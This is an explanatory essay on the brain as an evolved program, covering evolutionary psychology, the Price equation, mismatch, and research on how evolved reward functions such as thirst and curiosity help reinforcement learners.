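# The human brain as a product of natural selection, and why it is hard to reproduce in software

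## What it means to call the brain an evolved program

The human brain turns signals from the senses and the body into behaviour. Like the heart and the liver, it is a product of natural selection, and nobody designed it. Over many generations, inherited variations became common if they led their bearers to leave more surviving descendants and died out if they led to fewer. Since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have been trying to reproduce in software some or all of what the brain does, such as planning a journey or learning a language. The difficulty of doing so depends partly on the brain's origin. People inherit hunger, fear, curiosity, affection and a liking for status, and no document explains how brain tissue produces them.

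In *What Is Thought?*, Eric Baum calls the mind an evolved program and treats it as a compact piece of code. The computer scientist Tony Hoare rejected this view in his review of the book, *Yes we think, but not like a machine does* (2004), writing that almost everything known about the brain highlights its differences from a computer. Who is right depends on how broadly "program" is defined.

### The sense in which the brain is a program

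At its most modest, a program is a rule that takes an input and a stored state and yields an output and a new stored state:

(behaviour, new state) = *f*(input, old state)

Someone smells smoke, remembers leaving a pan on the stove, runs to the kitchen, and now has a memory of a ruined dinner. In the formula, *f* stands for whatever the neurons did to turn the smell and the old memory into the run and the new memory. It doesn't have to be digital or give the same answer every time, since it may return probabilities.

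The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, gave the fullest account of the brain as an evolved program. In *Toward Mapping the Evolved Functional Organization of Mind and Brain*, they call the brain an "organ of computation", meaning that its physical structure embodies programs that process information, and that the structure exists because it embodies those programs. The heart's thumping is a by-product, since animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. The brain's heat is also a by-product, since animals have brains because brains used information to regulate the body and its behaviour in ways that helped their owners reproduce.

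Selection can build such a program without a designer. Tooby and Cosmides (2015), in *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, use the example of a lion. Running helps an animal survive if it runs away from the lion, but not if it runs towards it. So selection cannot favour running in itself, only a link between information (there is a lion) and behaviour (run the other way). Some piece of tissue has to produce that link, and a mutation that changes how the tissue grows changes the link. Animals with the better link leave more descendants, so the better wiring spreads until the whole species has it. After enough rounds of this, the species has circuits that work as rules.

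From this the two conclude that the brain is literally a computer. They also make a bolder claim, that the mind consists of a great many specialised programs. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, had already contrasted that view with the idea that the mind is a general-purpose computer programmed by culture. Many psychologists dispute the bolder claim. Even if they are right, the term "program" still applies in its modest sense, because a single general learning rule would still be a rule.

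### What the brain lacks

A brain has nothing like a laptop's software, which the owner can delete, copy to another machine or replace overnight. It also had no programmers, and there is no specification of what each part should do.

Milinkovic (2026), in *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*, argues that brains do compute, but with no clean line between the algorithm (the software) and the physical material that runs it. In this account, causes operate at every level from ion channels (pores in a cell's membrane) through the branches of single neurons to rhythms across the whole brain, and a change at one level alters what happens at the others. Milinkovic builds a contested theory of consciousness on this. The observation about levels can stand without that theory, since nobody knows of any part of the brain that could be wiped and reloaded while the rest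 stayed as it was.

As for the programmer, there were only random mutations and the unequal survival of their carriers.

The brain also comes with no specification of what its physical states represent. In *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, Wolpert and Korbel (2025) distinguish "constructed" computers from "non-constructed" ones. An engineer who builds a chip decides beforehand which voltages count as 0 and which as 1, a key that Wolpert and Korbel call a decoding map. Nobody has the decoding map for a brain, a cell or an ant colony, so scientists have to infer one, and the same physical system often fits many maps, each implying a different computation. A researcher who records a neuron's electrical pulses does not know in advance whether the information is in their number, their timing, or something the electrode cannot detect. The genome guides the growth of cells but contains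 no table of which activity stands for what.

### Does the word "program" beg the question?

The neuroscientist Romain Brette thinks these gaps rule out describing the brain as a program. *Brains as Computers* (Brette, 2022) defines a program as a set of explicit instructions that fully specify a system's behaviour in advance, and a computer as a thing that one can program. On that definition, somebody or something must be able to change the brain's program at will. Brette argues that evolution is a programmer only metaphorically, because selection among random changes is not programming. The brain is also its own programmer only metaphorically. A cat's brain changes as the cat learns, but no cat can program itself to play chess. The connections between neurons don't qualify as the software either, since they are far from the only thing in a brain that changes.

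Brette also argues that it is circular to explain the mind by saying that the brain computes and stores memories. In the seventeenth century a "computer" was a person who did sums, and "memory" was something that people had. Engineers later borrowed these words for machines, so using them to explain the mind only redescribes it in terms that came from human mental life.

Brette and Hoare both point out that a system can obey laws without running a program. For example, software can predict where Mars will be next year, but Mars itself isn't running a program.

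The best reply is to give up the strong definition and keep the modest one. Miłkowski points out in *Objections to Computationalism* that some devices compute without loading any software. A logical AND gate, for example, outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Nobody programs it, and it contains no software to delete, but it still computes. So the absence of software in the brain does not show that the brain doesn't compute.

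If a thing can compute without software, we need another reason to say that the solar system doesn't compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) sets out several, and the one that fits brains best is the mechanistic account. On this account, a system computes if its parts are organised so as to have a function, and that function is to transform signals by rules that depend only on certain differences between the signals, not on what they are made of. The planets have no function. Neither does a rock warming in the sun, even if someone labels its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1. A useful test is whether the thing can make an error. A calculator with a broken circuit gives a wrong sum, but no path a planet takes would count as an error. Brains do make errors in this sense, and Tooby and Cosmides's history of selection explains how a brain could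 have a function when nobody designed it.

The reply works, but it assumes that the rules don't depend on the material, and Milinkovic denies something close to that. Brette's warning also applies to anyone who infers from "the brain is a program" that it must contain code we could extract. The brain can still be called an evolved program in a modest sense. It is a physical process that turns inputs and stored state into behaviour by rules, and it exists because such processes helped ancestors reproduce.

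A person can also object to calling the brain a program and still accept that a computer could simulate it. The philosopher John Searle argued for decades that running a program is not enough for having a mind. He held that a computer could go through all the steps of a conversation in Chinese without understanding a word. Yet in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he says that a computer could obviously simulate the operations of the brain.

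### Fitness, reward and value

Five terms from biology and computer science recur in any discussion of what brains are for.

**Fitness** is the expected contribution of a gene or an organism to later generations, counting effects on relatives. Suppose a gene inclines a woman to share food with her sister's children. A niece or nephew is half as likely to carry that gene as her own child, so two extra nieces or nephews who survive add about as much to the gene's fitness as one extra child of her own.

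An **adaptation** is a trait that exists because it raised fitness in past environments. A baby cries when her parents leave her alone in the dark because crying kept babies from being eaten where the species evolved. She does so even in the suburbs, where, as Tooby and Cosmides remark, there are no hyenas. A useful trait isn't always an adaptation. People play the piano with abilities that selection favoured for other reasons, much as they can use a hair-dryer to dry fruit.

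**Reinforcement learning** is learning by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. A toddler who tries every kitchen cupboard, finds biscuits in one, and goes straight to it the next day has learned in a similar way.

The **reward function** is the rule that turns events into the reward a learner learns from. A parent who makes a star chart is writing down a reward function, such as one star for brushed teeth and two for a tidy floor. The chart doesn't specify how to tidy the floor, so a child who pushes everything under the bed also gets two stars.

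A **value function** is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or a plan. Someone who decides that a bakery queue is worth joining is using one to forecast a reward they haven't yet received. Experience corrects the forecast. If the forecast was 8 and the bun turned out to be a 4, a learner that moves its estimate a quarter of the way towards each new result will forecast 7 next time. Because a learner uses these forecasts to choose, it can choose badly when they are wrong, even if its reward function is good.

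### One dessert and three objectives

The brain's objective can mean what natural selection favored, what the reward circuits score highly, or what the person wants. Selection "favored" a variant only in the sense that it left more copies than others did. The three objectives can differ widely, as they can for a diner who has finished a large meal and is looking at the dessert menu.

Natural selection favored traits that helped our ancestors reproduce. Sugar is rare in nature and gives quick energy, so ancestors who ate it whenever they found it plausibly left more descendants. Henning Fenselau, who led a 2025 study of the "dessert stomach", explains the appetite for dessert this way in Max Planck Neuroscience's *Dessert stomach emerges in the brain*. The explanation is reasonable, but the experiments did not test it. In any case, nothing in the brain of someone eating dessert computes how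 many descendants will result.

The brain's reward circuits respond to something much more immediate than reproductive success. *Thalamic opioids from POMC satiety neurons switch on sugar appetite* (Minère, Wilhelms, Kuzmanovic and colleagues, 2025) examined a group of neurons that make mice feel full. When full mice ate sugar, the same neurons also released an opioid, a morphine-like substance made by the body, into the paraventricular thalamus, and the mice kept eating. Ordinary food and fatty food did not activate this pathway. When the researchers blocked it, full mice ate less sugar, while hungry mice ate as much as before. Mice that had never tasted sugar released the opioid at the first drop, which suggests that they did not have to learn the trigger. The circuit thus follows roughly the rule "sugar, even when full", regardless of the effect on health or offspring.

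The evidence in humans is more limited. When volunteers in a scanner received a sugar solution through a tube, the same region responded. This shows that a similar circuit is at work, but not that it determines who chooses sweet food.

The diner also has goals of her own. She remembers the cheesecake here as excellent, and that memory reflects her value function. But she would also like to fit into a suit by June, does not want to be the only one at the table eating, and may wish she did not care for sweet things at all. If she orders a coffee instead, she has passed up a reward by the standard of her reward circuits, but she has done what she meant to do. The choice has almost no effect on her fitness, since sugar is no longer scarce and one dessert will not change how many children she has.

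None of the three is the "real" objective underlying the others. Selection explains why the circuits exist, and the circuits, together with a lifetime of learning, help to explain why she wants what she wants. But what causes her to want something is different from what she wants. Tooby and Cosmides make a similar separation in biology. They define the function of an evolved mechanism as how it spread itself in ancestral environments, and they exclude "contributing to personal goals" from that definition.

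### Three things that "replicating the brain" can mean

Somebody who proposes to replicate the brain in software may have any of three projects in mind.

The most familiar way to reproduce the brain in software is to match its abilities, by writing programs that can translate a contract, prove a theorem or work out why a boiler is leaking. These programs are judged only by their performance, so their inner workings can differ from the brain's, just as an abacus and a pocket calculator both add correctly but have no parts in common.

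Another approach is to match the brain's motives, so that the software pursues what people pursue and hesitates where they hesitate. Anyone who tries this has to specify which objective to copy. A machine that aimed at fitness would pursue descendants more obsessively than almost any human does. One that copied only the reward circuits would seek sugar even on a full stomach. Copying a person's considered wants would require finding out what they are, and they differ from person to person.

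The last is to copy a particular brain, so that the software has that person's memories and behaves as they would. The missing decoding map matters most here, because whoever makes the copy has to decide which physical details to keep. If Milinkovic is right about how tightly the levels are linked, there may be no level below which the details can safely be ignored.

Difficulty in one of these projects does not imply difficulty in the others. A chess program can beat its author without wanting to win, so some abilities do not require human motives. A mouse feels hunger and fear and likes sweet food but will never do algebra, so some of the motives can exist without the abilities. The lack of a scanner fine enough to record the chemistry at each connection between neurons is an obstacle to copying a brain, but not to writing a translation program, because the programmer does not need to know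 how a human translator's neurons work. Milinkovic doubts that digital machines as now built could have minds like ours, but accepts that they can become more capable.

A faithful copy of a person would have that person's abilities and motives even if nobody understood them, just as a photocopier can reproduce a page in a language its user cannot read.

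## Why natural selection produced drives and not a desire for offspring

Natural selection favoured whatever led to more descendants, yet it left people with appetites for food, company, sex and status. Many people also want children, and some go to great lengths to have them, but hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. A man who did would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and he would care about dinner or a promotion only so far as they led to more babies.

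Tooby and Cosmides gave the best-known explanation for this in 1992, when they described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers. An adaptation-executer follows inherited mechanisms that worked well enough for its ancestors, whereas a fitness-maximiser would work out in each situation how to leave the most copies of its genes. To explain why a woman salts her eggs, Tooby and Cosmides would ask what sort of liking for salt she inherited, and how it suited the body's need for salt and the chances of finding any in the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. Someone who saw her as a fitness-maximiser would instead ask how the salt increases her fitness. Tooby and Cosmides accept that some evolved mechanisms pursue goals, but these are immediate goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant.

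### What selection responds to

An equation devised by George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, helps to explain how this could happen. It splits the change in a trait's average, from one generation to the next, into two parts:

change in the average = (how far the trait and fitness go together among the parents) + (how far offspring differ from their parents, averaged with more weight on parents who had more offspring)

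In symbols, slightly simplified from Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Here *z* is a parent's score on the trait and z̄ is the average score. A parent's relative fitness, *w*, is its number of offspring divided by the average number, so *w* averages 1. Δ*z* is the difference in score between a parent and its offspring, and E means "the average over all parents".

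A parent with twice the average number of offspring counts twice in the next generation, so the offspring's average score is E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)). Subtracting the parents' average, E(*z*), gives the change in average score, E(*wz*) − E(*z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*). Because *w* averages 1, the first two terms are the covariance of *w* and *z*, which is positive when high scorers tend to have more offspring.

Take four imaginary ancestors who differ in how much they like sweet food, and pretend for simplicity that each child has one parent.

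| Parent | Liking for sweet food (*z*) | Offspring | Relative fitness (*w*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| D | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |

The parents' average liking is 4. The average of *wz* is (1 + 1 + 9 + 9)/4 = 5, so the covariance is 5 − 4 = 1. If the children match their parents exactly, the children's average is 5. If every child is half a point below its parent, the second term is −0.5 and the children's average is 4.5.

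Now suppose that D eats a sweet but poisonous berry and dies childless, while C has six children. D's relative fitness falls to 0 and C's rises to 3. The average of *wz* is (1 + 1 + 18 + 0)/4, which is still 5, so the next generation likes sweet food exactly as much as it would have otherwise. Only the average effect of the liking mattered, which is what Tooby and Cosmides mean when they write that selection cannot "see" an individual in a specific situation. Selection here is just the difference in numbers of children, which existed only after D was dead, so it could not have protected D from the berry. The children inherited a taste that would help them for as long as sweet things were usually good to eat.

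Price also showed that the covariance between a trait and fitness equals the trait's variance times the slope of the line that best fits fitness against the trait. Once everybody likes sweet food equally, the variance is zero and selection on the trait stops, but the liking remains. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argue that most of an organism's design is likewise the product of selection that has already finished.

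The equation alone doesn't rule out a desire for descendants. Gardner stresses that it is an identity, true by definition, and doesn't predict what will evolve. Critics have compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. If ancestors who wanted descendants had left more of them than their neighbours and passed the desire on, the covariance would have been positive and the desire would have spread.

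The anthropologist Donald Symons offered a reason why natural selection did not produce a desire for offspring. Robin Dunbar, who studies the evolution of social behaviour, had suggested that a species' varied social strategies might all express one underlying rule, such as maximising the number of offspring reared. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, replied that such a rule would be like a chess program that consisted only of the instruction "win". That instruction is correct but doesn't help to choose a move. An ancestor who wanted descendants would still have had to decide whether to eat a berry, whom to trust and when to run, and the effect of each choice on the number of grandchildren would have appeared decades later, if at all. A liking for sweetness or a fear of heights could guide such choices without anyone having to work out their effect on reproduction.

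Tooby and Cosmides go further, saying that a goal such as maximising fitness is probably impossible to build into any computational system. That seems too strong. Real chess programs contain a definition of winning, along with methods for searching through moves and judging positions, and a person can decide to have as many descendants as possible and plan accordingly. Symons's comparison supports the weaker claim that the goal is useless without a great deal of other machinery. An animal that already has that machinery may gain little from adding the goal.

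### The dispute over whether people maximise fitness

Not everyone who applied Darwin to human affairs accepted this. In 1979 the anthropologist William Irons proposed that evolved tendencies lead people to behave in ways that maximise their inclusive fitness, which counts effects on relatives. Paul Turke, Monique Borgerhoff Mulder and others did related work in the 1980s, much of which involved counting children. J. H. Crook and S. J. Crook, for instance, compared Tibetans who married polyandrously (several husbands sharing a wife) with Tibetans who did not and concluded that polyandry promoted fitness in some of the conditions Tibetans had recently faced.

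Symons did not think this revealed much about the mind. The Crooks' conditions included landlords, monasteries and taxes, none of which had existed long enough to shape a psychological mechanism. He also pointed out that people who avoid oncoming trucks probably have more children than people who don't, but that the way to learn how they do it is to study perception and movement.

The biologist Austin Hughes objected that explaining present behaviour by past advantages is a weak method. He argued that if a behaviour is common now, a biological explanation should appeal to its effect on fitness now. Tooby and Cosmides answer that the consequences of what an organism does today cannot have built the brain that does it. If people behave in ways that suit their circumstances, that itself needs explaining, either by coincidence or by some mechanism that earlier selection produced. This answer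 is hard to fault, but it leaves open how flexible the mechanism is.

Turke thought it was very flexible. Symons reports Turke's view that consciousness lets people play out imagined scenarios, and that it evolved to deal with the new social conditions that culture keeps creating. The biologist Alexander (1990) added that people can pursue reproductive success without wanting it. They may seek status, which may go along with power, which may go along with wealth, which may go along with the resources for reproduction, and they may vehemently deny that they are after reproduction.

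Another objection is that organisms could still be maximising expected fitness even if this account of their mechanisms is correct. A chess program picks moves by executing instructions, and it picks them because they maximise its expected chance of winning. Executing adaptations might likewise be only how an organism maximises its expected fitness. Its expectations come from its ancestors' environment, so it makes mistakes when the environment changes. On this view, those mistakes don't show that the organism has a different goal, just as a chess program that loses after misjudging a position was still playing to win.

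The comparison works well for an animal in its ancestral surroundings, where both descriptions predict the same behaviour, but less well elsewhere. A chess program computes a new score for each position, even an unfamiliar one, and its programmers tied that score to winning. There is no evidence that human brains compute an expected number of descendants. No behaviour could count against the theory if "expected" were defined so loosely that a man who chooses a vasectomy was maximising his expected fitness for a Stone Age world.

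We can test the two views against each other in cases where something that used to go along with fitness no longer does. The people involved must know this, because mistakes made in ignorance fit either view. A maximiser would then change course, whereas an executer might well carry on. If people reliably found the fitness-maximising option in many kinds of problem that no ancestor had met, that would be good evidence for Turke.

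Symons's own cases suggest the opposite. Tobacco and cannabis had recently reached the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, and about half the men and a third of the women smoked. The anthropologist Robert Bailey had known Efe to walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk back the same day, for a supply that would last twelve hours. Men who smoked had less wealth, and men with less wealth had fewer wives. These are correlations, and addiction makes it hard to say what the smokers would have chosen without it. The stronger case is the ordinary couple in a rich country who stop at two children, even though they know from similar couples that they could have more.

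The quarrel has eased, and the two sides are now closer to dividing the work between them. Smith, Borgerhoff Mulder and Hill's review, *Controversies in the evolutionary social sciences*, found that studying psychological mechanisms and studying how behaviour fits its environment complement each other considerably, though the two approaches differ substantially in theory and method. Behavioural ecology, which studies how behaviour fits its environment, was growing rapidly when Nettle, Gibson and colleagues reviewed it in *Human behavioral ecology* (2013). *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* defends measuring fertility even if people don't maximise fitness, partly because selection still seems to be acting on modern populations.

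### Mismatch as the test

Mismatch occurs when an adaptation fails in an environment unlike the one in which it evolved. Tooby and Cosmides define that earlier environment as a statistical composite of the conditions that ancestors met, rather than a single place or period. The conditions are weighted by how common they were and how much they affected fitness, and the composite differs from one adaptation to another. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a proposed mechanism that dampens sexual interest between people who spent their first years together. Among ancestors, such people were usually siblings. They report that unrelated children raised together in small groups on Israeli kibbutzim showed little sexual interest in one another as adults. The mechanism would produce this effect even though avoiding a suitable partner does nothing for fitness.

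Behavioural ecologists also accept that mismatch occurs. *Applying Evolutionary Anthropology* uses their term "adaptive lag" for organisms that adapt more slowly than their environment changes. A single case of mismatch therefore doesn't refute their view. The more important questions are how common such failures are and whether they persist when people can see what is happening.

Food is the most familiar example. Symons suggested that we may learn more about inherited appetites from the sugar, salt and fat in fast food than from the diet of hunter-gatherers. If a liking for sweetness evolved where sugar was scarce, people should still want sweet things where sugar is cheap, even once they know too much of it harms them. Many do, which fits the executer view. But everyday observation can't separate inherited appetite from price, advertising and convenience, and eating too much may have little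 effect on how many children people have.

Women worldwide had about five children each in the 1960s and now have fewer than half as many. The usual mismatch explanation is that people who wanted sex and grew fond of babies had children anyway, so there was little selection for a strong desire to have many. Contraception then let people have sex without having children.

A defender of the view that people maximise their fitness can reply that a few well-educated children may eventually produce more descendants than a larger family would. Testing this requires counting grandchildren and later descendants as well as children. Unless small families turn out to have more descendants in those later generations, most people in rich countries are not maximising their fitness.

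Modern contraception can't fully explain why people in rich countries have so few children, because French birth rates began to fall in the late eighteenth century, long before the pill. The cost of raising children, women's education, competition for status and imitation of neighbours may all contribute, and calling this a "mismatch" doesn't show which of them matters most. Now that people can choose how many children to have, those who actively want many will tend to have more. If any of that desire is heritable, the Price equation suggests that selection should be making it more common.

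A new environment might even stop an adaptation from developing. Symons discusses Margie Profet's proposal that nausea in early pregnancy protects the embryo by putting the mother off food whose taste or smell signals toxins. Women in a few cultures reportedly don't have this nausea, and nearly all of those cultures live on maize. One suggestion is that their diet prevents the nausea by leaving them short of the vitamin niacin. Symons calls it an open question whether pregnancy sickness is otherwise universal.

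Mismatch is loosely defined. According to Cofnas (2016), researchers describe it as an essential departure from the ancestral environment without defining what makes a departure essential. A new environment is not enough to show mismatch. *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024; also published by ProSocial World, 2024) notes that many species cope badly with new environments, while others do so well that we call them pests. An explanation that invokes mismatch therefore needs evidence of what the trait was for, which feature of the environment changed, and that this change did the harm. Popular accounts of modern anxiety or loneliness often offer only a guess about what the trait was for.

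### Elisabeth Lloyd's criticism

Elisabeth Lloyd, a philosopher of biology and that tutorial's first author, had earlier criticised evolutionary psychology more broadly. Lloyd (1999), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, examined the field's most celebrated experiments, in which Cosmides used a puzzle called the Wason selection task. Suppose the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be over eighteen. Four cards each have a person's drink on one side and their age on the other, and the visible sides read "beer", "cola", "25" and "16". Most people correctly say that to check the rule you must turn over "beer" and "16". When the same puzzle uses only letters such as *p* and *q*, most people get it wrong. Cosmides argued that people do well when the rule is a social contract, in which someone must meet a requirement to get a benefit, because selection gave the mind a specialised procedure for catching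 cheats.

Lloyd accepted that the content of the rule makes a difference, but not that the experiments showed why. The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had proposed that people learn general patterns of reasoning about permissions and obligations from everyday life, and Lloyd argued that this explained the results about as well. Cosmides treated meeting a requirement as a kind of cost, which made most permissions look like social contracts. Lloyd countered with the rule that you may donate blood if you are HIV-negative. Being HIV-negative is a requirement, but donors don't give anything up to meet it. Later experiments by Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug found that a social contract alone did not improve people's reasoning, but it did when they took the point of view of someone who could be cheated. This is evidence that cheating matters, but it doesn't show whether the skill of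 detecting it is innate or learned.

Lloyd also argued that the experiments did not meet the standards of evolutionary biology. Cosmides and Tooby had not shown that the supposed cheat-detector was a distinct biological trait, checked whether variation in it correlated with variation in fitness, or ruled out other explanations of its origin.

Symons had already replied to the second of these demands. The design of the eye's lens is enough to show that it is for focusing, without comparing the family sizes of people whose eyes focus well and badly. Correlations with fitness can also mislead. Even if fever fights infection, the animals with the highest fevers may still have the fewest offspring, because they were the sickest. And if selection has made a trait universal, no inherited variation remains to correlate with fitness, as in the Price equation when the variance is zero.

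This reply is sound, but it doesn't meet Lloyd's other demands. Researchers infer a cheat-detector from people's answers to puzzles and can't inspect it as they can a lens, so there is much less evidence for the argument from good design. *The role of 'the environment' in cognitive and evolutionary psychology* raises a related difficulty. Saying exactly what a mental mechanism is for seems to require detailed knowledge of the ancestral environment, and for most mental traits we have little of that knowledge.

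Lloyd also worried that Cosmides's theory is about perceived costs and benefits, while selection acts only on real ones. The theory's defenders have a better answer to this objection. Selection requires only that perceived and real costs and benefits went together on average in the past, as sweetness did with calories. Lloyd accepts that such a link would be enough, but asks for evidence of it.

Some newer work tries to meet criticisms of this kind with experiments. Researchers had long compared countries to find out whether women's and men's partner preferences follow from evolved differences or from unequal incomes. Berggren and Bergh cast doubt on those comparisons by showing that the link between gender equality and sex differences within groups of similar cultures differs from the link between those groups. *Partner preferences for resources adapt to income and gender economic inequality*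 therefore tests preferences by varying income and inequality directly. Such an experiment can show how preferences respond to circumstances, but not how they evolved.

Lloyd's criticism weakens the claim that the mind contains many specialised programs more than it weakens the claim that people execute adaptations. A brain with a few innate drives and one powerful, general way of learning would also execute adaptations. A person with such a brain could learn from experience to spot cheats, and still eat dessert when full and stop at two children.

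## Why a learning animal does better with rewards other than fitness

An animal that can learn does not need to inherit a rule for every choice, but a reward only for having offspring would teach it too slowly. In principle, it could learn from that reward alone to eat, drink and keep away from cliffs, since all of these lead to more offspring. Symons's remark about the chess program that consists only of "win" therefore applies less to an animal that can learn. Computers have learned superb chess from little more than the rules and a reward for winning. But they needed millions of games, and an animal cannot live millions of lives to learn which choices lead to offspring.

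The computer scientists Satinder Singh and Andrew Barto and the psychologist Richard Lewis asked what rewards a learner like this should have, and answered with a definition and simulations. In the simulations, learners rewarded only for fitness ended up less fit than learners also rewarded for other things.

### Two loops, one inside the other

The inner loop is reinforcement learning within one life, during which the animal's reward function stays the same. The outer loop is selection. Animals whose reward functions led them to learn useful behaviour leave more descendants, who inherit those reward functions with small changes.

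Selection and learning capture different facts about the world. Animals everywhere need water, so selection can build in a reward for drinking. The route to the nearest stream differs from valley to valley, so each animal has to learn it where it lives. Selection therefore sets the reward function, and the animal learns the value function from experience.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the best reward function as the one whose learner achieves the highest fitness, averaged over the environments it is likely to meet. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, later wrote this as a formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

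*r*\* = arg max over *r* in *R* of E[*F*(*h*)], where *e* ∼ *P* and *h* ∼ ⟨*A*(*r*), *e*⟩

*A* is the learner, including how fast it learns and how far ahead it plans. *R* is the set of reward functions it could have, *r* is one of them, and *A*(*r*) is the learner with that reward function. The environment is *e*, and *e* ∼ *P* means that it is drawn at random with probabilities *P*. The angle brackets stand for the learner living in that environment, and *h* is its history, which is everything it observed and did. The history is also random, because the same learner in the same environment could live many different lives. *F* assigns each history a number, its fitness, and E averages this number over environments and histories. "Arg max" picks the *r* with the highest average, which is called *r*\*.

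The learner tries to get as much *r* as it can. It never has to know *F*, which is used only in the outer loop.

The set *R* includes a reward for fitness itself, such as 1 for each birth and 0 for everything else, so the best reward function in *R* is by definition at least as good as that one. The formula doesn't show whether any other reward function is better.

### A small example

A hypothetical animal lives for ten days and eats one fruit a day, either sweet or bitter. In four valleys out of five, only the sweet fruit is nourishing, and in the fifth, only the bitter fruit is. Each nourishing meal adds one offspring, but all the births come after the last meal. The animal picks at random on the first day. After that, it repeats its choice if the last meal brought a reward and switches if it didn't.

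An animal rewarded for births gets its reward too late to learn from it, so it switches fruits every day and eats five nourishing meals wherever it lives. An animal rewarded for sweetness settles on the sweet fruit on the first or second day, so on average it eats 9.5 sweet meals and 0.5 bitter ones.

| Reward for | Offspring where sweet fruit nourishes (80% of valleys) | Offspring where bitter fruit nourishes (20%) | Average |
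|---|---|---|---|
| Births | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sweetness | 9.5 | 0.5 | 7.7 |

Sweetness is the better reward because it yields an average of 0.8 × 9.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 7.7 across the valleys, even though it yields only 0.5 in one valley out of five. If every valley became the bitter kind, the animals that liked sweetness would be mismatched to their environment.

Rewarding sweetness would also do worse than rewarding births if the animal could tell from one meal how many offspring would follow, and counted them as a reward immediately. An animal rewarded for births would then average 9.5 in both kinds of valley.

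### Thirst in a world that counts only food

Singh and his co-authors tested the idea in a simulated world called Hungry-Thirsty, a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food is in one corner and water in another, and their positions change only between lives. The learner can try to move north, south, east or west, and it can eat or drink. Eating relieves its hunger for one step, but fails while it is thirsty. Drinking relieves its thirst, which then has a 10% chance of returning at each step.

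Each step without hunger adds 1 to fitness, and drinking adds nothing.

The learner's value function estimates the value of each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. Singh and colleagues tested the learner with 3,240 reward functions, simulating lives of 75,000 steps with each. Every reward function assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Some rewarded the learner for not being hungry and gave 0 otherwise. Others could use any two numbers, one for hungry and one for not hungry. The rest could also take thirst into account.

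This was the best of them:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Eating still brings by far the largest reward. But the learner is nearly always hungry, and while hungry it loses an extra 0.04 for every step that it is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on food included some penalty for thirst, and 0.04 was about the right size. With much larger penalties, learners kept their thirst down but ate too rarely.

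A penalty for thirst helps a learner even when fitness depends only on food. A learner rewarded only for food has to discover that an earlier drink made the present meal possible, while one penalized for thirst gets feedback as soon as it drinks. Drinking leads to eating in every version of this world, so a built-in reward for drinking saves each learner from having to discover the connection.

The simplest reward, a positive number for food and 0 for everything else, did very badly. Singh and his co-authors suggest that it failed to encourage exploration. The learner's estimates of each action's value start close to zero. If it gets a small negative reward at every step when it is hungry, the actions it has tried soon look worse than the ones it hasn't, so it tries new ones. A reward function without negative numbers doesn't have this effect. Some of the benefit of a good reward function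 therefore comes from exploration and has nothing to do with water. But the two-number functions could also penalise hunger, and the best reward function still did better, so taking thirst into account also helped.

### Play and curiosity

In another simulated world, the same kind of search produced something closer to play than to a bodily need like thirst. Two boxes stood in corners of the grid, and to get food the learner had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, each life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half, so nothing the learner did in that time could add to its fitness.

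The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry learner less for opening a box (−0.01) than at most other moments (−0.05). Learners with this reward function spent the first half of their lives running between the boxes and opening them. When food appeared, they could exploit it at once, whereas learners rewarded only for eating had to start learning about boxes then.

The psychologist Clark Hull held that all motivation comes either from bodily needs or from things an animal has learned to associate with satisfying them. On that view, curiosity would be learned. Singh and colleagues review the evidence that led most psychologists to reject this. Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without any other reward, and hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space instead of eating. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little chance to link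 exploring with food. Learned rewards also stop motivating animals once they no longer predict food, whereas exploring keeps its appeal.

The evidence suggests that curiosity is innate, and the simulation shows how selection could have favoured it, but not that it did. Singh and his co-authors conclude that motives such as curiosity differ only in degree from those such as hunger. Sex predicts descendants more directly than childhood play does, but both are only predictors, and in that sense every innate reward is a proxy for fitness.

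### Simulations in which the evaluation evolved

The researchers tested every reward function on a list in these simulations, so nothing evolved. In an earlier simulation, from 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman did use evolution. Each agent in their population had two neural networks, both of which evolved. One chose actions, and the other evaluated the results. These evaluations trained the first network. In Singh and colleagues' terms, the evaluating network was closer to a ready-made value function than to a reward function.

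Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, adopted this arrangement but thought that Ackley and Littman had made the judging too easy. Ackley and Littman's judging network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, the two quantities that determined which agents reproduced and which died. Batali and Grundy wanted to know whether good judgement could evolve without such a hint.

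Each world had sixteen numbered states and four actions for moving between them. Each state added −1, 0 or 1 to an agent's fitness. The agents received only the state's number, in binary, not its fitness. In each generation, agents with higher average fitness were more likely to leave copies of their networks, with random changes. These copies were made from the parent's initial weights (connection strengths), so offspring inherited nothing the parent had learned.

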